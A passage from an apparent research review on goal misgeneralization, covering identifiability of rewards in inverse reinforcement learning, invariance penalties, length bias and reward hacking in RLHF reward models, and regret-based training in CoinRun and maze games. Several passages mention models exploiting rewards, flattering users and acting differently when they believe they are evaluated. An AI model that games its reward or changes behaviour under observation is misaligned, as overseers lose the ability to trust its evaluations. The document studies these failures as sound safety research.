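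Passing the test does not guarantee a useful answer from limited data. Suppose the engineer, instead of swapping the wires, makes each button send the robot to the wrong room 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, but a robot that likes room B now presses green 72.7% of the time, and one that likes the green button still presses it 73.1% of the time. The observer would need about 50,000 presses for that difference to reach two standard errors.

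*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more serious example, also with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 for each step in one of the states. The agent's actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and very little effect in the second. The pair of environments passes the rank test, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behaviour almost perfectly in both. In a third environment, a policy trained on the reversed reward scores about 4.8 points below the best possible.

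To address this, they measure how different two environments are by the angle between the two sets of reward changes that leave behaviour the same. The larger the relevant angle, the lower the guaranteed limit on error in a new environment. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed one agent north and another east. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the recovered reward worked better in two environments that neither agent had experienced.

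### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who can design the environments may need very few of them. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of *d* states. Their two-stage procedure assumes that the reward depends only on the state and that the agent always acts optimally, with no randomness.

The experimenter first looks for the states that the agent likes most and least. In each experiment, the experimenter pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choices eliminate half of the candidates. Then, in each state besides these two, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying there permanently and accepting a gamble with a chance $\alpha$ of ending up in the worst state and $1-\alpha$ of ending up in the best. The value of $\alpha$ at which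 the agent is indifferent shows where the state lies between the two extremes. The experimenter finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, for all the states at the same time.

The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough. They reveal the reward up to a constant and a choice of units. Amin and Singh regard this as no real loss, since an agent behaves the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. If the agent's choices are entropy-regularized and the observer knows $\eta$, the observer can also recover the units, because how random the choices are shows how strongly the agent prefers one action to another.

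Few experimenters can change an environment so freely. Amin and Singh also study one who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like a square *y* on the way. Walls that put *x* at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four can reveal that the agent will settle for *y*. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, even the best method that used a single maze misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

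*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the observer choose from a fixed list of environments. The method picks the one that should reveal most about what earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. The version with a proven guarantee, which begins by cycling through the list, caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

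The method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it places equal value on all the squares it can reach. An observer can therefore learn about an agent's goal even when the agent cannot achieve it.

Villin and colleagues also bound how badly the inferred reward can perform in an environment outside the list. Part of the bound shrinks with more demonstrations. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the listed ones, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

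### What no number of environments reveals

Rolland and colleagues prove that in environments with an *exogenous* variable, an observer cannot identify some parts of the reward from the agent's behaviour, however many such environments the observer uses. An exogenous variable is one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Suppose the robot gets 5 extra points whenever it rains. The robot cannot change the weather, so the extra points never influence its choices, and its behaviour won't reveal them even if the observer watches it in places with different climates.

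This gap does not affect some predictions. Rolland and colleagues show that if watching the agent in a third environment would reveal nothing more about its reward, then any reward that fits its behaviour in the first two also gives the right behaviour in the third. In a grid with changing winds, they could not recover the reward from any number of agents. But after they observed four agents under different wind patterns, the policy they trained for a new pattern matched the one trained on the true reward.

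The prediction can fail once the agent gains control over the variable. A robot that liked rain might behave very differently if someone gave it a cloud-seeding machine, and its earlier behaviour would have given no warning. More capable agents are likely to influence things previously out of their reach, so this is a serious limitation when inferring their goals.

Restricting the possible rewards in advance can make the reward identifiable when the environments alone do not. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates regardless of what it does. With 400 states, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities (the firm's output, its existing capital and its new investment), two environments determined the weights exactly.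 The observer has to know the right quantities beforehand, much as a user of ICP has to supply the candidate variables.

### Why two environments can suffice

IRM can need more environments than there are nuisance features, because each environment adds only one equation. An environment is far more informative in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer knows how the agent acts in every state. With 18 states and five actions, two environments give 90 equations for 36 unknown values. Inverse reinforcement learning gets more from each environment because it makes stronger assumptions, not because it detects invariance better.

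The observer and the agent both have to know the dynamics. If the agent has a false belief about them, the observer can mistake that belief for a different goal. Suppose the robot wants to be in room B but doesn't know the wires have been swapped. It keeps pressing green 73% of the time, and an observer who assumes it understands the wiring will conclude that it likes the green button itself.

The behaviour must also be close to optimal, in a way that the observer can model. Cao and colleagues' formula requires $\eta$ and $\gamma$, which nobody can read off a trained network. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of behavioural models, a reward inferred in one environment has no guarantee under different dynamics or a different discount rate, even one that is almost equal to the original.

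Finally, the agent must have one fixed reward, and the observations must cover all the states that matter. Two CoinRun generators that both put the coin at the wall would not help, because no run would pass through a state with the coin anywhere else. The theorems also assume a list of states, which would be far too long to use for an agent that plays from pixels, so the observer would have to replace it with learned features. Learning those features brings back the difficulties of IRM. Some researchers do add IRM's penalty to inverse reinforcement learning.

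*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that experiments like Amin and Singh's can identify a goal in principle, but says they require strong assumptions, including full observability, optimal behaviour and perfect generalization to new environments. An agent that misgeneralizes probably doesn't meet the last assumption, at least if it also becomes less competent in new environments.

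*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that results on identifying rewards typically assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how the observer collects the data. If the agent behaves differently when it thinks someone is evaluating it, a finite set of observations may not be enough to determine its goal.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a parallel tradition in economics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. It concludes that both can predict behaviour accurately in new conditions when their identifying assumptions are at least approximately correct. When the assumptions are wrong, a model of the agent's reward can fail as badly as a model that only copies the agent's past actions.

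### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

An observer who cannot identify the goal might still be able to rule out some future actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out when this is possible for an agent that chooses what it expects to be best according to its own causal model of the world. At first, they assume that the observer can see the quantity the agent is trying to maximize. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer doesn't know how the agent's model extends to new environments.

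In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. During training, 40% of patients are at the first level. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Across all patients, treatment 1 works in 60% of cases and treatment 0 in 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the first level.

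The training data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so treatment 1 may not be the best choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has.

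Across the models that fit the data, the advantage the AI sees in treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if this whole range lies on one side of zero. The range depends heavily on how common the new condition was in training. If a share *p* of the training patients had been at the first level, with the same success rates among them, the lower end would be $1.5p-1$, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 once *p* exceeded two-thirds.

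Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range, provided the AI is grounded in all of them. A trial in which everyone took the second drug would settle the question here, but that trial would be the new environment. If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure will change, past behaviour can't rule out any decision. Even if they know that 90% of the new patients will be at the first level, but not why, Bellot and colleagues' formula still allows an advantage anywhere from about −0.55 to 1.

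Relaxing the other assumptions widens the range further. The next table returns to the case where a drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at the first level.

| What the observer assumes about the AI | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the effects in training exactly | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| It knows them approximately | −0.55 | 0.88 |
| It pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of recorded successes as successes | −0.64 | 0.82 |
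| It pursues something with no known link to recorded successes | −1 | 1 |

In the second row, the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Bellot and colleagues also allow for an AI that notices a difference between two options only if it exceeds some margin. The observer can then rule out an option only if another beats it by more than that margin.

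The last two rows matter most for goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues object that results on predicting agents in new environments take the agent's utility as given and fixed, although training may have produced a different goal. Bellot and colleagues' treatment of proxies partly answers this, because the observer needs to know only how closely the proxy matches the recorded outcome in training, not how it behaves in the new environment. But even a 90% match leaves a wide range in this example, and without an assumed link between the proxy and the outcome, past behaviour gives no information about what the AI will do.

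## Reward functions trained to be invariant

When an agent has too many states to list, researchers usually train a neural network to represent the reward. Several groups have tried to make such networks ignore whatever varies between environments. One method learns the reward from demonstrations of a task. Most of the others apply to the reward models that developers use to train language models.

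### Penalizing disagreement between experts

Ovinnikov and colleagues start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that experts take better paths more often. The probability of a path $\xi$ is

$$p(\xi)=\frac{\exp(\psi^{T}\varphi(\xi))}{Z}.$$

Here $\varphi(\xi)$ is a list of features that a network computes along the path, $\psi$ is a list of weights, and their product is the path's total reward. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

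The usual approach fits this model to all the demonstrations together. Suppose three equally long paths lead to the same corner of a grid, and 90%, 9% and 1% of the demonstrations follow them. The pooled fit gives the most popular path a total reward 4.5 units (the natural logarithm of 90) higher than the least popular one, even if all the experts wanted only to reach the corner.

Ovinnikov and colleagues instead treat each group of experts as an environment and add IRMv1's penalty. For this model, they show that the penalty for environment *e* is

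$$\Big\|\,E_{D_e}[\varphi(\xi)]-E_{p}[\varphi(\xi)]\,\Big\|^2,$$

the squared distance between the average features in that group's demonstrations and the average features of the paths that the learned reward predicts. All the groups share one prediction, so the penalty can be zero for every group only if their average features are equal. A feature that records the popular path averages 1 in one group and 0 in the others, so it always incurs a penalty. A feature that records arrival at the corner averages 1 in all of them.

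This requirement is strict. If one group of experts were clumsier and reached the corner less often, the penalty would also count against arrival, the most important feature.

Ovinnikov and colleagues tried the method on a grid much like this example, with three groups of very unequal size. Without the invariance penalty, the network overfitted the demonstrated paths and only partly recovered a sensible reward. With the penalty, the reward took the different paths into account, and raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.05 improved the result. On a second grid, five equally large groups all moved towards the same side. The invariance penalty recovered this shared direction, but a standard smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing abruptly, gave a simple reward that missed it. The evidence in both cases is a visual comparison of reward maps.

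### Robots with altered bodies

For simulated robots, Ovinnikov and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the experts' steps from the learner's, and used its output as the reward. Here *Y* indicates whether a step came from an expert. They added the invariance penalty to the discriminator's error in each environment.

After learning a reward from ten demonstrations, the researchers changed the simulation, trained a new policy from scratch on the learned reward, and scored the policy by the true reward. The table shows the scores after a change in body mass, with AIRL as the underlying algorithm. The ± figures show the spread across five training runs.

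| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

The invariance penalty clearly did better than no penalty on most of the robots. Its advantage over the smoothness penalty was large only for the humanoid, and for the other robots it was smaller than the spread. With two other algorithms, the invariance penalty had the highest average for all five robots, but the spreads were again wide, with the humanoid scoring 550 ± 1,692 in one case.

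The way the penalty strength was chosen makes these comparisons too favourable. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and reported the best performers for each robot. They measured performance by the true reward, which an observer trying to infer that reward would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same problem with IRM on images. Ovinnikov and colleagues call the lack of an automatic way to tune the penalty the main limit on the method's use.

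The researchers varied the robot demonstrations by adding random noise to the actions of trained policies, with a probability of 0.3 at each step, rather than by using experts with different preferences. The robot results are therefore evidence that the penalty helps with noisy demonstrations. Only the grid experiments tested it on experts who favoured different routes.

### Are private preferences an allowed intervention?

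Ovinnikov and colleagues say that groups of demonstrations may differ because the experts faced different dynamics, started from different states, or had private preferences on top of the shared task. Different dynamics and starting states do not change the reward. That is harder to defend for private preferences, because the model makes the probability that a step is optimal proportional to the exponential of the expert's reward. If an expert gets an extra 0.5 from a step, that probability is multiplied by about 1.65.

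This is an intervention on *Y*, which ICP rules out, and it changes the average of *Y*, which IRM rules out too.

The assumption is easier to accept if *Y* means "good for the shared task" and the experts' preferences only decide between equally good ways of doing it. But the demonstrations record what the experts did, which reflects their preferences as well as the task, so they don't provide this label.

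In practice, the penalty keeps whatever the experts' rewards have in common. That suits a designer who wants a robot to do the shared task. It is less useful to an observer who wants to know one expert's goal, because the penalty drops that expert's liking for the scenic route if the others don't share it, even though it is part of the goal. A preference that all the experts share stays in the reward, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

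### How length enters a reward model

Developers of language models face a similar problem with human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to score answers so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}.$$

The developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. *Y* is the rater's choice, and the developers hope *r* measures quality.

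Raters also respond to other features. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and the language of refusals as with text measures of the qualities the raters had been asked about, such as factuality.

The effect of length can be small in the preference data but large when a language model is trained on the reward. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 extra words. If two equally good answers differ by 20 words, it gives the longer one a 51% chance of being preferred. But a language model in training can write an answer 1,000 words longer, which raises the chance to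 88%.

### Causal reward models

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) introduces CausalRM, which is designed to separate quality from such features without being given a list of them. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into "causal" and "non-causal" parts and computes the score from the causal part alone. A second scoring network is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that impossible. A further training term limits how much information the causal part can hold, and a reconstruction term ensures that the two parts together still describe the answer.

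Yang and colleagues also added a misleading cue, a stock opening phrase, to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to a random 30% of both kinds. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward model scored the preferred answer higher. InfoRM, an earlier method, limits the information in the representation but does not split the representation.

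| Test | Standard | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same source as training | 67.9 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, other sources | 53.9 | 57.3 | 61.2 |

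CausalRM's scores also hardly depended on length in mathematics. When the researchers grouped solutions by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The other models' averages varied more, and these models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, the opposite of the usual length bias. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems from the same source, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard reward model.

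These are good results, but it is not clear that they come from separating causes from other features. The method does not compare environments. Its training objective puts whatever predicts the rater's choice into the causal part and removes it from the other part. In the planted data, when only one of two answers had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94% of the time, so the objective favours keeping the phrase in the causal part. The limit on information may explain much of the robustness. On dialogue from the same source, the phrase lowered accuracy by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

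In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) require the designer to name the unwanted feature. When that feature is length, they sort the answers into bins by length and penalize any difference between the bins' score distributions. A "conditional" version does this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After training with a standard reward model, a language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.78%. But the user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the test measured how consistently the model used the phrase, not whether it would flatter users who are wrong.

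The penalty can also remove real differences in quality from the reward. If longer answers are better on average, a correct reward is distributed differently across length bins, and the basic version penalizes the reward for that. In a test on film reviews, the conditional version reduced accuracy for all three topics that the researchers had linked to positive reviews, in one case from 74% to 56%.

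Another approach makes the reward model more sensitive to the features that should matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore other differences, such as length and style.

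With a nine-billion-parameter model, this method, called Crome, raised accuracy on the RewardBench test suite from 81.2% to 87.8%. Accuracy rose by 8.5 to 9.7 points on safety, reasoning and difficult chat questions. Crome was also more accurate than an earlier augmentation method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning. With another model, however, Crome beat the earlier method by only 1.1 points overall and did worse on difficult chat questions.

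### When every rater likes long answers

Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between an answer's good qualities and its reward would stay the same with different raters, while other correlations might change. But if raters everywhere prefer longer answers, the correlation between length and reward is just as stable.

Suppose two groups of raters approve or disapprove of single answers. Both groups approve of 90% of good long answers, 70% of good short ones, 40% of bad long ones and 20% of bad short ones. Half of the answers in each group are good. In group 1, 80% of the good answers are long, compared with 50% in group 2. Half of the bad answers are long in both groups. With unlimited data, the probability of approval is as follows.

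| Variables used | Group 1 | Group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| Quality | 0.86 if good, 0.30 if bad | 0.80 if good, 0.30 if bad | Rejected |
| Length | 0.71 if long, 0.34 if short | 0.65 if long, 0.45 if short | Rejected |
| Both | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 or 0.20 | The same | Kept |

ICP returns both quality and length, and rejects the set containing only quality. IRM would also keep both, because the same classifier using both is best in each group. Length is a parent of the rating here, much as an evaluator's judgement can be a parent of the reward. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram has an arrow from length to the rater's label.

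The main objection to using invariance to remove rater bias is that it keeps any bias the raters share. The methods that do remove the effect of length use information that the ratings do not contain. Wang and colleagues specify length as the unwanted feature. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) starts from a fixed list of features, namely length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In Crome, a language model chooses which qualities count, and no rater judged the tied pairs to be ties. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the role of judgement in a footnote, where they explain that "true" causality refers to what the user believes is true.

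That judgement may also be partly wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that length bias is not well explained as just a spurious correlation, because an answer's length is related to how much information it contains. It also cites findings that existing corrections often go too far.

### Varying the raters

One reply to the objection is that raters do not all like length equally, so a varied pool could expose the bias. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how much length affected their ratings. People whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. A developer could use such comments to divide raters into environments.

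But disagreement about length is not enough. Suppose that half of all answers are long, and that being long raises approval by 20 percentage points in one group and 10 in the other. If both groups approve of good short answers 70% of the time, then they approve of good answers overall 80% and 75% of the time, respectively. Quality alone fails the test, and so does every other subset. Quality would pass if one group liked long answers exactly as much as the other liked short ones, but a designer could not count on finding such groups.

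Comparing raters could also remove features the designer wants to keep. When Chen and colleagues' participants scored the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100, the standard deviation was 25 for safety, 16 for factuality and 14 for helpfulness. These stated priorities were a poor guide to the concrete features people rewarded. But if people's ratings differ as much over safety as their stated priorities do, a method that keeps only what all raters agree on might discard safety and keep a widely shared taste for length.

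Finally, different raters may see different prompts. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) studied data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group rated only its own type of prompt, all three reward models tested were just under 55% accurate on the opposite combinations, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to prompts written to elicit harm. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the prompts between the groups. A varied pool of raters therefore works better if the developer assigns prompts at random.

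### Varying the answers

Edited answers give the designer more control. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and following instructions in the training data, then tested reward models on data where the correlation was negative. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. They recommend controlling such features when collecting preferences, and leave learning from several datasets at once to future work.

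A developer could lengthen some good answers and shorten others until length and quality are unrelated, which would make their separate effects easier to measure. But if the same raters judged the edited answers, they would still prefer the long ones, and length would remain a stable cause of their ratings. Editing makes the bias vary only if the new labels come from a different source.

In mathematics, a program or an answer key can determine whether a solution is correct. *One Bias After Another* uses school mathematics questions whose correct solutions can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. By its standard, length may affect the score, but padding should not make a reward model prefer an incorrect solution. If ratings are treated as one environment and checked solutions as another, length predicts approval in the first but may not predict correctness in the second. A designer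 still has to assume that what holds for school mathematics also holds for advice or essays, which have no answer key.

### Biases that replace length

Removing the influence of length from a reward can also make a language model rely on something else. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty.

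Lamparth and colleagues argue that unwanted features tend to be correlated with one another and partly informative about quality, so blocking one increases the pressure to exploit the rest. They call this reward bias substitution. Their experiment used a simple length penalty rather than an invariance method, but a method that removes only the features on a list could have the same effect.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The difference appears only in the answers the language model produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported the evidence needed to rule out substitution. They recommend obtaining this evidence by using the corrected reward to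 train the model or select answers, and then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness together.

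## Training agents across many environments

A designer who can generate new training situations may only need to include some in which the proxy fails, without correcting the reward or penalizing the network's features. Langosco and colleagues tested this by training CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of its training levels.

They counted capability failures and goal misgeneralization separately. An agent failed in capability if it died or got stuck on levels like those it had trained on. It misgeneralized its goal if it missed the coin and ran to the end on levels where the coin was placed at random. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels (2,000 of 100,000) made goal misgeneralization far rarer than when no training levels had random coins, and larger shares reduced it further.

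A maze game gave a less encouraging result. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was always in a region at the upper right corner during training. Langosco and colleagues varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. Training with larger regions improved the mouse's performance when the cheese could be anywhere, but the mouse kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. A likely reason is that the mouse lost little by heading for the corner in these levels, since the cheese was always nearby.

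### Rare levels and average loss

Ordinary training penalizes a proxy by how often it fails multiplied by how much reward each failure loses. Suppose 1% of training levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and an agent that pursues the proxy loses all the available reward, one unit, in each of them and nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is 0.01, although its loss in the worst level is 1. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent.

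Abdel Sadek and colleagues build on this difference between average and worst-case loss. They define the *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ as its shortfall from the best possible result there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the average discounted reward under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary training aims to minimize average regret over a fixed mixture of levels, while *minimax regret* training aims to minimize regret in the level where it is highest. In both cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training may return any policy within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the optimum.

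Their first theorem covers ordinary training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing. If $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$, training may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment. This policy falls short of the best possible result on the intended goal by more than $\beta C$, where $C$ is the minimum shortfall for a level to count as distinguishing. With $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.9$, the shortfall is more than 0.81. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome because it does not model inductive bias.

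Under minimax regret, by contrast, every policy that training may return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result on any mixture of the same levels in deployment. Because the agent observes the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret in any of them. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture. If the agent observes only part of the level, the bound grows by the lowest worst-case regret that any single policy can achieve.

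### Regret-based training in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key helped the mouse open more chests. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that valued keys as a goal in themselves would waste time collecting extra ones. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguished between the possible goals from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

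With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. So 2%, which made a large difference in CoinRun, is not always enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game.

The regret-based methods use an adversary, a procedure that selects levels in which the agent's regret seems high. Prioritized level replay stores the high-regret levels that the generator happens to produce. ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels. Both methods require the best possible score in each level, which the researchers either estimated as the highest score the agent had ever achieved there or computed exactly from the map with a separate program.

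In the corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact best scores did well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

The other versions failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, because an adversary cannot select levels it never encounters. ACCEL's standard edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that did this, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if the original mixture had no distinguishing levels. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is, but the edits must be able to create levels where it differs from the goal. For example, edits that move only the walls would leave the cheese in the corner, so they could not separate reaching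 the cheese from reaching the corner.

In the keys game, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best scores. The agent rarely does well by chance in a level with only three chests, so its best score there is lower than the best possible score. ACCEL therefore underestimates regret in the levels that would have corrected the agent.

Selecting levels with low scores instead of high regret would avoid this estimate, but the adversary would then keep choosing mazes with no route to the cheese, which teach the mouse nothing. Those mazes have zero regret, because even the best possible score is zero.

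The guarantee also requires training in distinguishing levels, so it does not cover proxies that no training environment can vary. The reward in the distinguishing levels must be correct too. If an engineer assigns the reward and always misjudges a certain kind of program, an honest system has high measured regret on those programs. The adversary would then select more of them and make the problem worse.

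### What each method needs to know

Ordinary training, invariance penalties and regret-based selection can all work without a list of proxies, but each needs other information.

| Method | What the designer needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on pooled levels | A large enough share of distinguishing levels | The proxy's failures are too rare or cost too little |
| IRM or V-REx | Environment labels, and enough suitably different environments | The proxy looks equally reliable in every labelled environment |
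| Regret-based selection | A way to find or create distinguishing levels, and the best possible score in each level | Distinguishing levels never appear, or their regret looks too low |

The example with 1% distinguishing levels shows how much the invariance penalties depend on the labels. Suppose two generators contribute equally to training, and distinguishing levels make up none of the first generator's output and 2% of the second's. If risk means lost reward, the proxy has risks of 0 and 0.02, with a variance of 0.0001. V-REx would need a penalty weight of $\beta=10{,}000$ to bring the penalty up to 1.

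If the designer instead labels the distinguishing levels as a separate environment, the proxy's risks in the two environments are 0 and 1, and their variance is 0.25. But V-REx gives each environment equal weight, so the proxy's total risk is 1 even before the variance penalty. Most of the benefit comes from giving the rare levels more weight, which ordinary training could also do.

### Solving CoinRun without new rewards

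These methods all need rewards in the distinguishing levels. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that did not need them. After training on the usual levels, it explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward.

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin, and the agent then trained on the coin reward for 100,000 steps.

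The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Coin reached |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Even the baseline that always moves right gets the coin more than half the time, and the ordinary agent's small advantage over it may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. But the ACE agent's behaviour did change as intended. In one level where the ordinary agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

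The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is premature. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues do not report how an agent trained with real rewards on random coins would have scored. ACE is proprietary, and they tested it in only one game. It also needs to explore levels that distinguish the candidate goals, though it needs no rewards in them. Finally, a person can easily recognize a coin in a picture, but would find it much harder to choose between two images or transcripts if the candidate goals were telling the truth and telling the evaluator what the evaluator believes.

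### Goals left over from earlier training

Many agents train in several stages, with a different objective in each. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied what agents retain of the earlier objectives. The researchers trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout, such as a red cross, while others had a second stage with a new goal. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. The researchers then tested each agent in 276 new environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs.

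Although training had never required the agents to choose between the objects in such pairs, their choices were fairly coherent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

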